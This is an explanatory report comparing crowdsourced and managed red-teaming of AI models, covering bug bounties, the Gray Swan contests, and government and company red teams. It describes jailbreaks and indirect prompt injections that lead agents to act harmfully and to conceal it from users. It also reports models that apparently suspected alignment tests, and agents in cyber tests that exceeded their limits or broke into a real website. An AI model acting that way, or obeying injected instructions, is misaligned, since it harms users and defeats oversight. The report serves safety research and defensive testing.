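# Crowdsourced and managed red-teaming of AI systems: coverage, depth and consistency

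## What red-teaming is and who does it

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. With AI models, this mostly involves writing inputs meant to make the model break its rules, reading the output and trying again. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of prompts, whereas a red-teamer can change approach after each answer. This flexibility makes one exercise hard to compare with another, a drawback noted in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

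A company can invite thousands of strangers to attack its model and pay them for what they find, which is usually called crowdsourced red-teaming. In managed red-teaming, the company selects and briefs a handful of testers and keeps them on. People disagree about which approach finds more failures, which finds worse ones, and whether the testers in either can agree on what a failure is.

The term "red team" comes from war games. In the tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). By the 1960s, the US military was formally using the term for the side that played the Soviet Union (*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). The US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s, where the term still has a narrow sense. The glossary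 of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. In AI, the meaning has widened to include provoking a model into giving undesired or merely incorrect answers (*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, 2024). In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC registered a project to write guidance on AI red-teaming, including its terminology.

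### One test from start to finish

Suppose a museum puts a chatbot on its website to help children through a treasure hunt of forty riddles. The chatbot may give hints but must never reveal an answer. Before opening day, the museum wants to know whether a determined child could talk the chatbot into revealing one.

The organiser first sets the scope, which covers what testers may attack, what counts as a failure, and how long they have. Here, testers may attack the chatbot but not the ticketing system, a failure is any reply from which a child could read off an answer, and testing lasts two weeks. A scope can be much looser. Ofcom describes open-ended exercises, which look for any unexpected harm, alongside targeted ones.

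The testers then try to get the model to answer requests it ought to refuse. An input that succeeds is a *jailbreak*. Many jailbreaks are narrow, so a wording that gets the answer to riddle 17 may not work on riddle 18. A *universal jailbreak* is one technique that works across a whole set of forbidden requests, in this case all forty riddles. It is much worse if it spreads, because anyone who has it can reuse it without having to devise new attacks.

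The *judge* is the person, panel or program that then decides which attacks succeeded. The decision is easy if the chatbot replies "the answer is a clock". But if it replies that the thing has a face and two hands and hangs on the wall, sensible people could disagree about whether that is a hint.

Programs that act as judges can make cruder mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. In the paper's worked example, a judge catches 90% of real successes but also flags 30% of harmless replies, and 5% of attacks really succeed. Of 1,000 attacks, 50 succeed, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 285 of the 950 harmless replies, so about six in seven reported jailbreaks are false.

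The organiser can use the judge's decisions to calculate an *attack success rate*, usually the share of attempts that succeeded. The next step is *triage*, the sorting of incoming reports into valid, duplicate, out of scope and false. If thirty testers report the weakness at riddle 17, the museum has one valid finding and twenty-nine duplicates. A report about getting into the ticketing system is out of scope, however interesting it is. A report is false if the "answer" the chatbot revealed was wrong.

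For each valid finding, the tester or a member of staff writes a report with the exact conversation, the version of the chatbot and how often the attack works when repeated. The museum then fixes the problem, perhaps by retraining the model or by adding a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs. Finally, the testers replay the original attack and try variations on it. They also check that the chatbot still gives hints, because one that refused to discuss riddles at all would be secure but useless. Majumdar and colleagues think this loop of tracking, prioritising, fixing and checking separates red-teaming from a performance. Experts told Ofcom that some firms skip the fix because they are eager to release a product.

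Running the attacks can take less than half of the work in red-teaming. Ofcom estimated that a hypothetical social media company testing a chatbot for the first time, with help from automated tools, would need 143 person-days. Of these, 55 would go to running the attacks and the rest to planning, analysis and writing up. The estimate excluded the cost of any fixes.

### Who may test, and who directs the work

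The distinction between crowdsourced and managed red-teaming combines two questions. The first is whether anyone may test or only people the organiser has chosen. The second is whether the testers or the organiser decide what to attack. The answers vary independently across the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who may test | Who directs the work | What the organiser pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
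| Open bounty | Anyone, or anyone who passes a light check | Mostly the testers, within published rules | Each valid flaw |
| Prize competition | Anyone who registers | The organiser sets the goals; testers choose how to reach them | The best results |
| Public event | Anyone who attends | The organiser sets the challenges and the time limit | Often nothing, sometimes prizes |
| Paid crowdworkers | Anyone who qualifies on a work platform | The organiser, through assigned instructions | Time or completed tasks |
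| Invited bounty | A chosen few | Mostly the testers, within agreed rules | Each valid flaw |
| Retained experts | A chosen few | Shared: the organiser names the field, the expert picks the problems | Time |
| In-house team | Staff | The organiser | Salary |

Real programmes vary these usual forms. Even a *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report, can direct what testers look for. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, ran a bounty on its image features with the bounty firm HackerOne, it gave the hackers a list of descriptions of images to try to produce, initially 100 of them. Ofcom reports this case and also describes Meta's testing of its Llama 2 model, which involved 350 people, including outside experts, contract workers and about 20 employees. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test it, each for 10 to 40 hours and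 reportedly for about $100 an hour. The best-known public event took place the same year at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and Majumdar and colleagues call it the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

Paid crowdworkers are the hardest group to classify as either crowdsourced or managed, because almost anyone can join but the organiser assigns their instructions. Anthropic hired 324 of them for a study published in 2022, paid them $15 to $20 an hour, and collected nearly 40,000 attacks over eight months. Even these assigned instructions can leave workers a lot of freedom. In that study, they were essentially told to make the AI behave badly, and they chose their own subjects.

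That instruction is at one end of a wide range. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways. Some named a single area of risk and divided it into subcategories, and some never defined a harmful response. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

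Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, instead sort red-teaming by the testers' expertise into expert, public and automated kinds, and allow for hybrids. This distinction is useful because public testers may find failures involving language or culture that no specialist would think to look for. But it leaves out how much direction testers are given, so it misses that a specialist with a narrow brief may explore less than an amateur who is free to test anything.

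### Coverage, depth and consistency

Suppose the museum opens its chatbot to the public for a weekend. Beforehand, the staff list twelve ways it could go wrong, such as giving away answers, being rude to a child or inventing opening hours. Six hundred visitors test it and together find examples of eleven. Their testing has excellent *coverage*, which is the share of a system's possible kinds of failure that testing has reached.

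None of the visitors, however, gets more than one riddle's answer at a time. A puzzle designer whom the museum hires afterwards works for three weeks and finds a universal jailbreak that yields all forty. So the weekend did badly on *depth*: how hard to find, and how serious, the failures are that testing reaches. It also did badly on *consistency*, which is how far different testers and judges, given the same output, reach the same verdict. When two members of staff separately judged the same hundred conversations they disagreed on thirty, mostly over strong hints. (Some of their seventy agreements would have come about by luck, which the statistics that researchers use for this purpose take into account.)

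Coverage is the hardest of these measures to pin down because nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system can fail, so testers measure it against a list that someone drew up. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, counts how many of six threat categories produced a failure, and scores severity separately. The museum's eleven out of twelve would be less impressive if the staff had left ten other possibilities off their list.

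The organiser's instructions also steer testers towards some parts of the list. Feffer and colleagues tried to measure this effect using five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers. They had a language model rewrite each set to name one of three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. They then gave all 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the kind of harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 from changing the model under attack.

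More detailed instructions had no consistent effect. For harms to people's autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% under the broadest instructions to 15.3% under the most specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7% as the instructions became more specific. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, so finding few failures of some kind partly reflects the instructions. That seems right as a general warning, but the attackers in the experiment were AI models. Human testers get bored and stray from their instructions, so they may respond to them less strongly or differently.

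Deeper testing can find failures that are hard to reach but not serious. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that appears only after a long exchange, say more than twenty turns, because ordinary users do not behave like that. This is reasonable for a rude remark, but it is a poor rule when the concern is a malicious user, who may be willing to spend hours on the attempt.

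### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Much red-teaming is a search for examples of failure. If the chatbot gives away an answer in one conversation, and does so again on a second try, the museum knows that it can happen and can start on a fix without statistics. But developers and researchers increasingly want to measure how often attacks succeed as well. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how attack success rates have become routine evidence that one system is safer than another, or that a fix has worked, and argues that the comparison is often unsound.

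They object that two success rates can be compared only if the testers have settled what counts as success, what range of forbidden requests the attacks are drawn from, and what conditions attackers work under, including how many tries they get. Testers who are hunting for examples rightly leave most of this open. Say the museum's testers make 1,000 attempts and succeed in 40, a rate of 4%. If they spend the next day repeating the wording that worked, the rate climbs, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

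The success rate also depends on the unit counted. If those 40 successes came from 15 of 50 sessions and involved 6 of the 40 riddles, the rate is 4% by attempt, 30% by session or 15% by riddle.

A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that finds some. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides for a fixed set of 520 prompts, treating each prompt as an independent trial. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has about a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a model that fails once in 2,000 has a 77% chance. A pass does little to show which of the two was tested, because both would probably pass. It multiplies the odds that the tested model is the less safe one by 0.77.

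A modest test can give good evidence about frequent failures but almost none about rare ones, which may be the catastrophic ones. For example, if a model fails either once in 100 prompts or once in 200, and such a test finds no failures, the odds that it has the higher failure rate fall by a factor of nearly 14.

Kaur argues that skilled attackers can provide better evidence of a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts, provided that their success depends on how safe the model is. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten safe ones. If that campaign fails once, the failure is as strong evidence of safety as a clean run of roughly 4,400 prompts in the rare-failure case above. If the campaign would instead break nine in ten models of either kind, its failure would provide no evidence of safety.

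## The case for opening testing to many outsiders

Programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," meaning that if enough people examine a program, every fault will look obvious to someone. Technology companies came to depend on this idea in the mid-2000s, when they began releasing software faster than their own testers could check it. By the early 2010s, Google, Facebook and others had made it standard practice to pay strangers for reports of flaws. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace this history in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events.

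The saying suits AI models because nobody can list everything a user might type or a model might reply. Developers also don't fully know what is in the training data, so a model may have failures that no one at the company has thought to look for. Outsiders bring different guesses about where a model might fail. A nurse might ask about drug doses in hospital shorthand, and a fraudster will ask for things an honest engineer might not think of.

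Numbers help too, even if the newcomers think much like the staff. A model that fails once in 2,000 prompts would, by Kaur's calculation, probably pass a test of 520. A public contest in spring 2025 averaged about 82,000 attempts on each model. If those had been independent prompts of the same kind, such a model would have failed about 40 times. (Contestants repeat themselves, so the real gain is smaller.)

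The argument from independence is about what happens after someone finds a flaw. A developer that discovers a serious failure just before a launch has a reason to play it down, and its employees have jobs to protect. Hackers faced a similar problem with ordinary software in the late 1990s, when most companies were more likely to threaten them than reward them. Some hackers published the flaws they found on open mailing lists, which put pressure on companies to fix them.

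Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) apply this experience to AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They argue that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI systems lags far behind that in software security, and propose three changes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that developers could reproduce flaws and sort reports more easily. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes with a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who keep to the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, because a jailbreak found on one company's model often works on another's.

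Public legitimacy would be a reason to invite outsiders even if they found nothing new. Calling an output harmful means deciding whose interests count, and Singh and colleagues ask who gets to make that decision. They describe events that gave people outside the industry a say. In the AI Democracy Projects, state and local election officials joined AI and election experts to rate five models' answers to election questions for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. In the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma, the organisation Black Tech Street helped run an event that combined red-teaming with exploring how AI might be used in areas of Black life. Such events also teach people how models fail, which Singh and colleagues count as a benefit in itself.

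### How a bounty works

A bounty's rules have to state in advance what the organiser will pay for, because nobody assigns the work. When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety because such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks that hijack an AI *agent* (a model that acts for its user, such as by browsing or sending email), leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways around account restrictions.

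OpenAI still excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as making a model use rude language or repeat something easily found with a search engine. The entry rules also still reflect the 2023 objection. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that a flaw must have a clear set of steps that would fix it. A tendency to stereotype people would be hard to submit because it may have no such fix.

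OpenAI's rules on evidence are demanding. An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least 50% of the time, and researchers may use only their own test accounts as victims. The 50% rule screens out flukes, but staff can apply it only roughly. If they repeated each reported attack ten times and accepted those that worked at least five times, they would accept an attack with a true success rate of 40% about 37% of the time and reject one with a true rate of 50% about 38% of the time.

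A more serious drawback is that the rule leaves out attacks that seldom work but are easy to repeat. A malicious email that hijacks one assistant in twenty falls well short of the rule's standard, but someone who sent it to 100,000 assistants would still hijack 5,000.

Payment depends on the kind of flaw. At launch, the Safety Bug Bounty offered up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem, with the amount at OpenAI's discretion, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Conventional security flaws earn far more, although most rewards in the first days of the 2023 bounty were between $200 and $300. Fortune (2023) found one of $6,500. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI had rewarded 409 security flaws by March 2026.

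OpenAI then raised its security rewards steeply in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, describes extra pay for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* cites the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, for which the reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The announcement covered only security flaws, so it did not close the gap between rewards for security reports and rewards for safety reports.

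The large rewards for jailbreaks are in more restricted programmes. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a bounty on biological risks into a continuing private programme and doubled its top reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is also continuous, and researchers must apply to join. Accepted researchers receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the company's current filters, the Constitutional Classifiers. They look for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer the questions in detail. Anthropic announced that an earlier round paid up to $15,000 for one.

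| Programme | Who may take part | What earns a reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Hijacked agents, leaks of confidential information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 at launch |
| OpenAI security bounty | The public | Conventional security flaws | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Private participants | Universal jailbreaks on a set biological challenge | $50,000 |
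| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants | New universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | $35,000 |

The public can report many flaws in the products around a model, but the big payments for breaking the model's own refusals go to people the companies have let in. This restriction is reasonable, since a company can hardly give a list of dangerous biological questions to everyone who asks. But it means the bounties with the highest stakes do less to widen the range of attackers. Cyberattack is a partial exception, as Anthropic invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks that unlock dangerous hacking help from its Fable 5 model.

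Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a researcher can work for weeks and earn nothing if someone else reports it first. Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, and OpenAI excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known, as Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) notes. Yet under Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, a technique that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability, which raises its severity. Both rules make sense, because bounties pay for new information while the scale estimates danger. But researchers have little financial reason to check whether a well-known jailbreak still works.

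Legal protection also varies. A 2024 version of OpenAI's bounty policy extended its safe harbour to research on model issues, although OpenAI did not normally pay for them. Anthropic had HackerOne's "gold standard" safe harbour on an earlier disclosure programme, which it has since merged into its main bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). A company can waive only its own claims, so OpenAI tells researchers who test its agents' connections to other firms' tools to obey those firms' terms.

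Outsiders who join a testing programme may have to keep their findings secret. Participants in Anthropic's model safety programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem. Secrecy is easy to defend while a method of extracting biological weapons information still works, but after the flaw is fixed it is harder to reconcile with the argument that outside testers are independent, because they cannot put pressure on the company by publishing, as hackers could in the 1990s.

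### Two public contests

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests online, held the larger of two recent ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios in which an agent had simulated tools and a rule it must not break. In one, a shopping assistant had information that its customer was 14 and had to refuse to buy a gun. Other scenarios tested whether agents would leak private information, produce prohibited content or adopt goals that conflicted with their instructions.

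The organisers hid the names of the 22 models and added new scenarios each week. A program judged each submission within moments, and contestants could appeal its decisions to human experts. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every kind of scenario it faced.

Attacks worked best when contestants hid instructions in something the agent would read, such as a web page or a file. These *indirect prompt injections* succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Attacks that beat the more resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, which supports Longpre and colleagues' proposal that companies share reports with each other.

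The prize pool was $171,800, or about $2.77 per success. OpenAI now offers about as much as the entire pool for one exceptional security flaw. But the $2.77 leaves out most of the cost, including building the 44 scenarios, running the models 1.8 million times and settling the appeals. Much of the contestants' labour was also in effect unpaid. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI reportedly paid its GPT-4 experts, the pool would have covered less than an hour from each contestant, and they averaged about 900 attempts apiece.

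The successful attacks also differed in value. The organisers selected 4,700 of them for a benchmark, which works out at about $37 each. This figure isn't the price of a good attack, because the organisers took at most five for each pairing of model and scenario, so they could not have kept many more.

A second contest, with a prize pool of $40,000, dealt only with indirect prompt injection and set a harder goal. The attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. For example, an assistant sorting email might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and then omit the deadline from its summary to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. After removing duplicates, the organisers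 counted 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.63 in prize money for each. The higher price is weak evidence about whether models had become harder to break, because the two contests differed in their goals and in how they counted successes.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scored scenarios, and Opus in 13. Newer models may do better. When the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. All these figures probably overstate the danger from a single message in ordinary use, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger.

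In the second contest, successes kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts. This supports the argument from scale less strongly than it first appears to, because a crowd reusing one trick would produce the same pattern as a crowd finding new ones.

In the replays, the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an openly available model, worked on Opus. Developers may therefore learn more from one success against a resistant model than from many against a weak one.

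The contests were only partly independent of the developers. Companies whose models were attacked helped pay for both contests, and staff from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic co-wrote the second paper. But Gray Swan gave the complete data from the second contest to the British and American government institutes, while each company received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. Officials can therefore compare companies without relying on what each chooses to reveal. The public cannot make these comparisons because it received only 95 attacks, all on a single model.

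### Easy finds, false reports and missing users

Critics of open testing say that rewards draw people to the easiest ways of earning them. The first contest partly rewarded the total number of successes, so anyone who had a wording that worked had a reason to reuse it. It also gave prizes for speed and for being first to break a model, which would have encouraged some people to try other approaches.

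Removing duplicates only partly solves this problem. In the second contest, the organisers compared a digital fingerprint of each attack, but changing one character produces a new fingerprint. Dziemian and colleagues later found families of nearly identical attacks that had been counted as separate successes. One contestant had supplied all 63 attacks in the largest family. Those repeats still had some value, because it took repetition to show that the weakness extended across 21 scenarios and nine models.

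In the same analysis, a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and a single contestant accounted for each of four of the five widely effective families. Open entry may be most useful for finding such people, who might never have applied for a job at an AI company. If so, the organiser gains less from another thousand average contestants than the total number of attempts suggests.

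Someone must then check what the crowd sends in. Contestants in the second contest submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, about eight for every success. Programs could judge them because each scenario had a fixed goal, but bounty reports describe problems that nobody has defined beforehand, so staff have to investigate them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI. OpenAI's new terms include a 15% bonus for a reproducible demonstration. Clubic notes that OpenAI does not present the change as a response to false reports, though it should make them less attractive to send.

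The people who take part are also a poor sample of the people who use AI. DEF CON's 2023 event scored its participants like players in a hacking game. Gray Swan's contest was public, but its organisers describe the contestants as expert red-teamers. This matters little when the goal is to find examples of failures, but it matters a great deal if someone uses the results to estimate how often ordinary people will come to harm.

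Few testers have good methods for studying ordinary users. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." The Adversarial Nibbler challenge, which began in July 2023, was one attempt. It asked the public to find innocent-looking requests that made image generators produce something harmful. This is closer to what might happen to a child doing homework than a contest to hijack an agent is. But one interviewee said that some security professionals don't accept work on fairness or ethics as red-teaming, so security bounties may be least likely to reward finding the failures that matter most to the public.

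Singh and colleagues object, more basically, that public events let people judge only systems that companies have already built. Gray Swan's contestants attacked several models before release, early enough for a developer to add protections but after the company had decided what to build and for whom. Singh and colleagues want people's everyday experience of harm to influence those decisions too, a contribution that no bounty pays for.

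## The case for a small standing team

A company can show a few trusted people things it can't show thousands of strangers, such as an unfinished model or the design of its filters. If those people stay on, they can also remember where the system failed last time and check whether the fix still works.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in this way. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave the British institute prototypes of safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse while the institute searched for universal jailbreaks on biological weapons. The institute could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger.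 OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep working.

This access makes each failed attempt more informative. Without it, a tester who gets a refusal learns only that the attack failed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers the scores that its filters assigned, so they could see whether a new wording had come closer to getting through. The testers could also start with an unprotected model and add defences gradually. The company's documentation helped them aim at promising targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

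A model's answers alone can mislead a tester. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release. The model answered correctly. But Apollo could also read its reasoning, which in 52% of samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison cases. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

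Time matters as well as access. CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team kept working, where a bounty hunter might well have given up, and combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

A retained team can also attack a system again after the developer repairs it. From May to August 2025, the British institute probed OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again. The two teams met about once a week. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. A bounty hunter who has collected the reward has less reason to test the repair.

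These are the companies' own accounts of partnerships they want to promote, and neither compares the results with what a crowd would have found. OpenAI also acknowledges that real attackers would lack the testers' access, so some of the failures would be much harder for them to find. The testers' success rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger from an ordinary criminal, and is more useful as a warning about what could happen if the details of the safeguards leaked.

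### Handling dangerous material

A working method for extracting weapons information from a model is safer when fewer people know it, which favors a small team. Some tests also need knowledge that a company can't easily get except from specialists. For its nuclear safeguards, for example, Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories, which supplied the subject expertise while Anthropic supplied the technical skill.

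But small, trusted teams can lose control of a test. OpenAI (2026) reports two such cases from that summer. In July, the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents live internet access and disabled their filters against cyberattacks, to measure how well they could break into a simulated network. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models. The institute noticed the activity three days after the test began, then contained it within about an hour.

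In the other case, the security firm Irregular had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real address, and a model broke into the real website. Privileged access risks losing control of a model as well as leaking a jailbreak, so testers who get more powerful tools than the public also need stronger containment.

### Microsoft's red team

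Microsoft formally established its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from this work. Only 24% of the products were models on their own, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The rest were applications, plugins and AI assistants, in which the model was one component among many.

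The team describes each threat in the same way. The *system* is the whole product under test, and the *actor* is the person the team is imitating. The team also records the actor's methods, the *weakness* they exploit, and the *impact*, which is the resulting harm. For example, a scammer might target an assistant that summarises a user's email. The scammer is the actor, the weakness is that the assistant can't reliably tell its instructions from the text of a message, and the impact might be stolen data.

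The actor may also be an innocent user, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for such a user to come across harmful content than for an attacker to make the model produce it. Their team has played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, and is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. This partly answers the complaint that nobody knows how to red-team for normal users, although a professional tester's idea of a grieving person may still be wrong.

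Microsoft advises starting with the impact of a failure and planning tests backwards from there. A model used to summarise patients' records could do much more harm if it fails than the same model used to write stories. The model's abilities matter too, since there is little point in testing a small model with coded messages it can't read. People who know where a product will be used can choose what to test better than strangers can.

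The team also looks for conventional security flaws in the software around AI models. In one operation, it found an outdated version of a common video component in an AI application that processed videos. An attacker could have used a malicious file to access internal resources and gain greater privileges. The component was then updated and isolated from the network.

This flaw wasn't in the model, so nobody with only a chat window could have found it. But a security researcher who could upload a video might have, and ordinary bug bounties reward such discoveries. So the case is better evidence for testing the whole system than for having employees do the testing.

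Specialist knowledge is a stronger reason to choose testers carefully. The team found that a language model could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but was less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. In several operations the team had to ask subject experts whether an output was dangerous. An organiser who needs a virologist can't rely on a crowd to include one.

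Bullwinkel and colleagues want to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, because they don't expect any amount of testing to make a system unbreakable. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, as Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. This approach suits a team that stays in place from one round to the next.

A team that remembers what it found in earlier products can also correct its own expectations. In April 2025, Microsoft published a list of the ways AI agents can fail, based largely on interviews and forecasts. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that a year of testing confirmed some of those predictions and disproved others. The team added seven categories, including one for sessions in which an attacker plants information early that distorts the agent's later decisions, although no single step looks alarming.

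Testers most consistently exploited breakdowns in human approval. An agent is supposed to ask its user before doing anything serious, but testers could wear users down with requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked minor. Microsoft argues that testing the model alone won't reveal long chains of this kind. It didn't say in the announcement which predictions had failed or how many engagements the changes were based on, so other organisations can use the categories but can't check how common each failure was.

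### How OpenAI chooses and briefs outside experts

A managed team can be made up of outside experts instead of employees. OpenAI has used outside experts since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company organises them.

Staff first decide which areas to test, based on early results and the capabilities they expect the model to have. For each area, they try to specify what could go wrong, who might cause it and who would suffer. They then look for people with the right knowledge, and vary the group by profession, education, age, gender, location and language. They prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for GPT-4, and misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. The experts can add areas once they start work,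 but the company's initial list partly limits what they are likely to find.

OpenAI also chooses which version of the system they see. Ahmad and colleagues set out the trade-offs:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What it can do before developers restrict it | It is harder to use and unlike the finished product |
| Early model with some safeguards | Whether its refusals work | Its safety still differs from the public version |
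| Pre-release model with safeguards on the model and the system around it | Whether these protections work together | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live product |
| Released product | How the full protections perform | Users already have it |

The earliest tests can lead to the most changes, but their results are the least representative of the final product. A standing team can test several versions during development, whereas a single campaign has to be run either early or late.

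OpenAI's written instructions to testers describe the model, its existing safeguards, the areas to prioritize, and how to report a finding. OpenAI lets testers explore freely when it is looking for unfamiliar risks, and specifies the threats in advance for more structured work. Testers may use the ordinary product, an API that lets them automate attacks, or an interface that shows several replies side by side.

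Each report usually contains the conversation, the kind of harm, a severity rating, and the tester's reasons for that rating. The reasons matter because outside experts and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. OpenAI's staff use the experts' judgement as evidence when deciding whether an example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one.

Some findings become permanent tests. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its safeguards against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI used their prompts as the starting point for a larger automated set that it could rerun with little effort. Such tests also preserve what a team has learned when a tester leaves.

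Ahmad and colleagues admit that red-teaming has several limits. It is expensive, and its results go out of date as models change. Testers may suffer from repeated exposure to disturbing material, and the attacks they discover can help criminals if leaked. As models become more capable, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous.

Ahmad and colleagues also worry about "picking early winners", because experts who test an unreleased model may gain an advantage over rivals in research or business. Invited testers could therefore lose that advantage as well as their fee if the company stops inviting them. Ahmad and colleagues suggest no specific remedy, but call for outsiders to set the thresholds a model must meet and for ways to hold developers accountable for what testers find.

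### Testers under pressure

Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them. This separation lets testers concentrate on attacking, but it also means that product teams can ignore the findings of even a good red team.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Five were university researchers, two worked for firms that clients hired to attack their systems, and most of the rest were at technology companies. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

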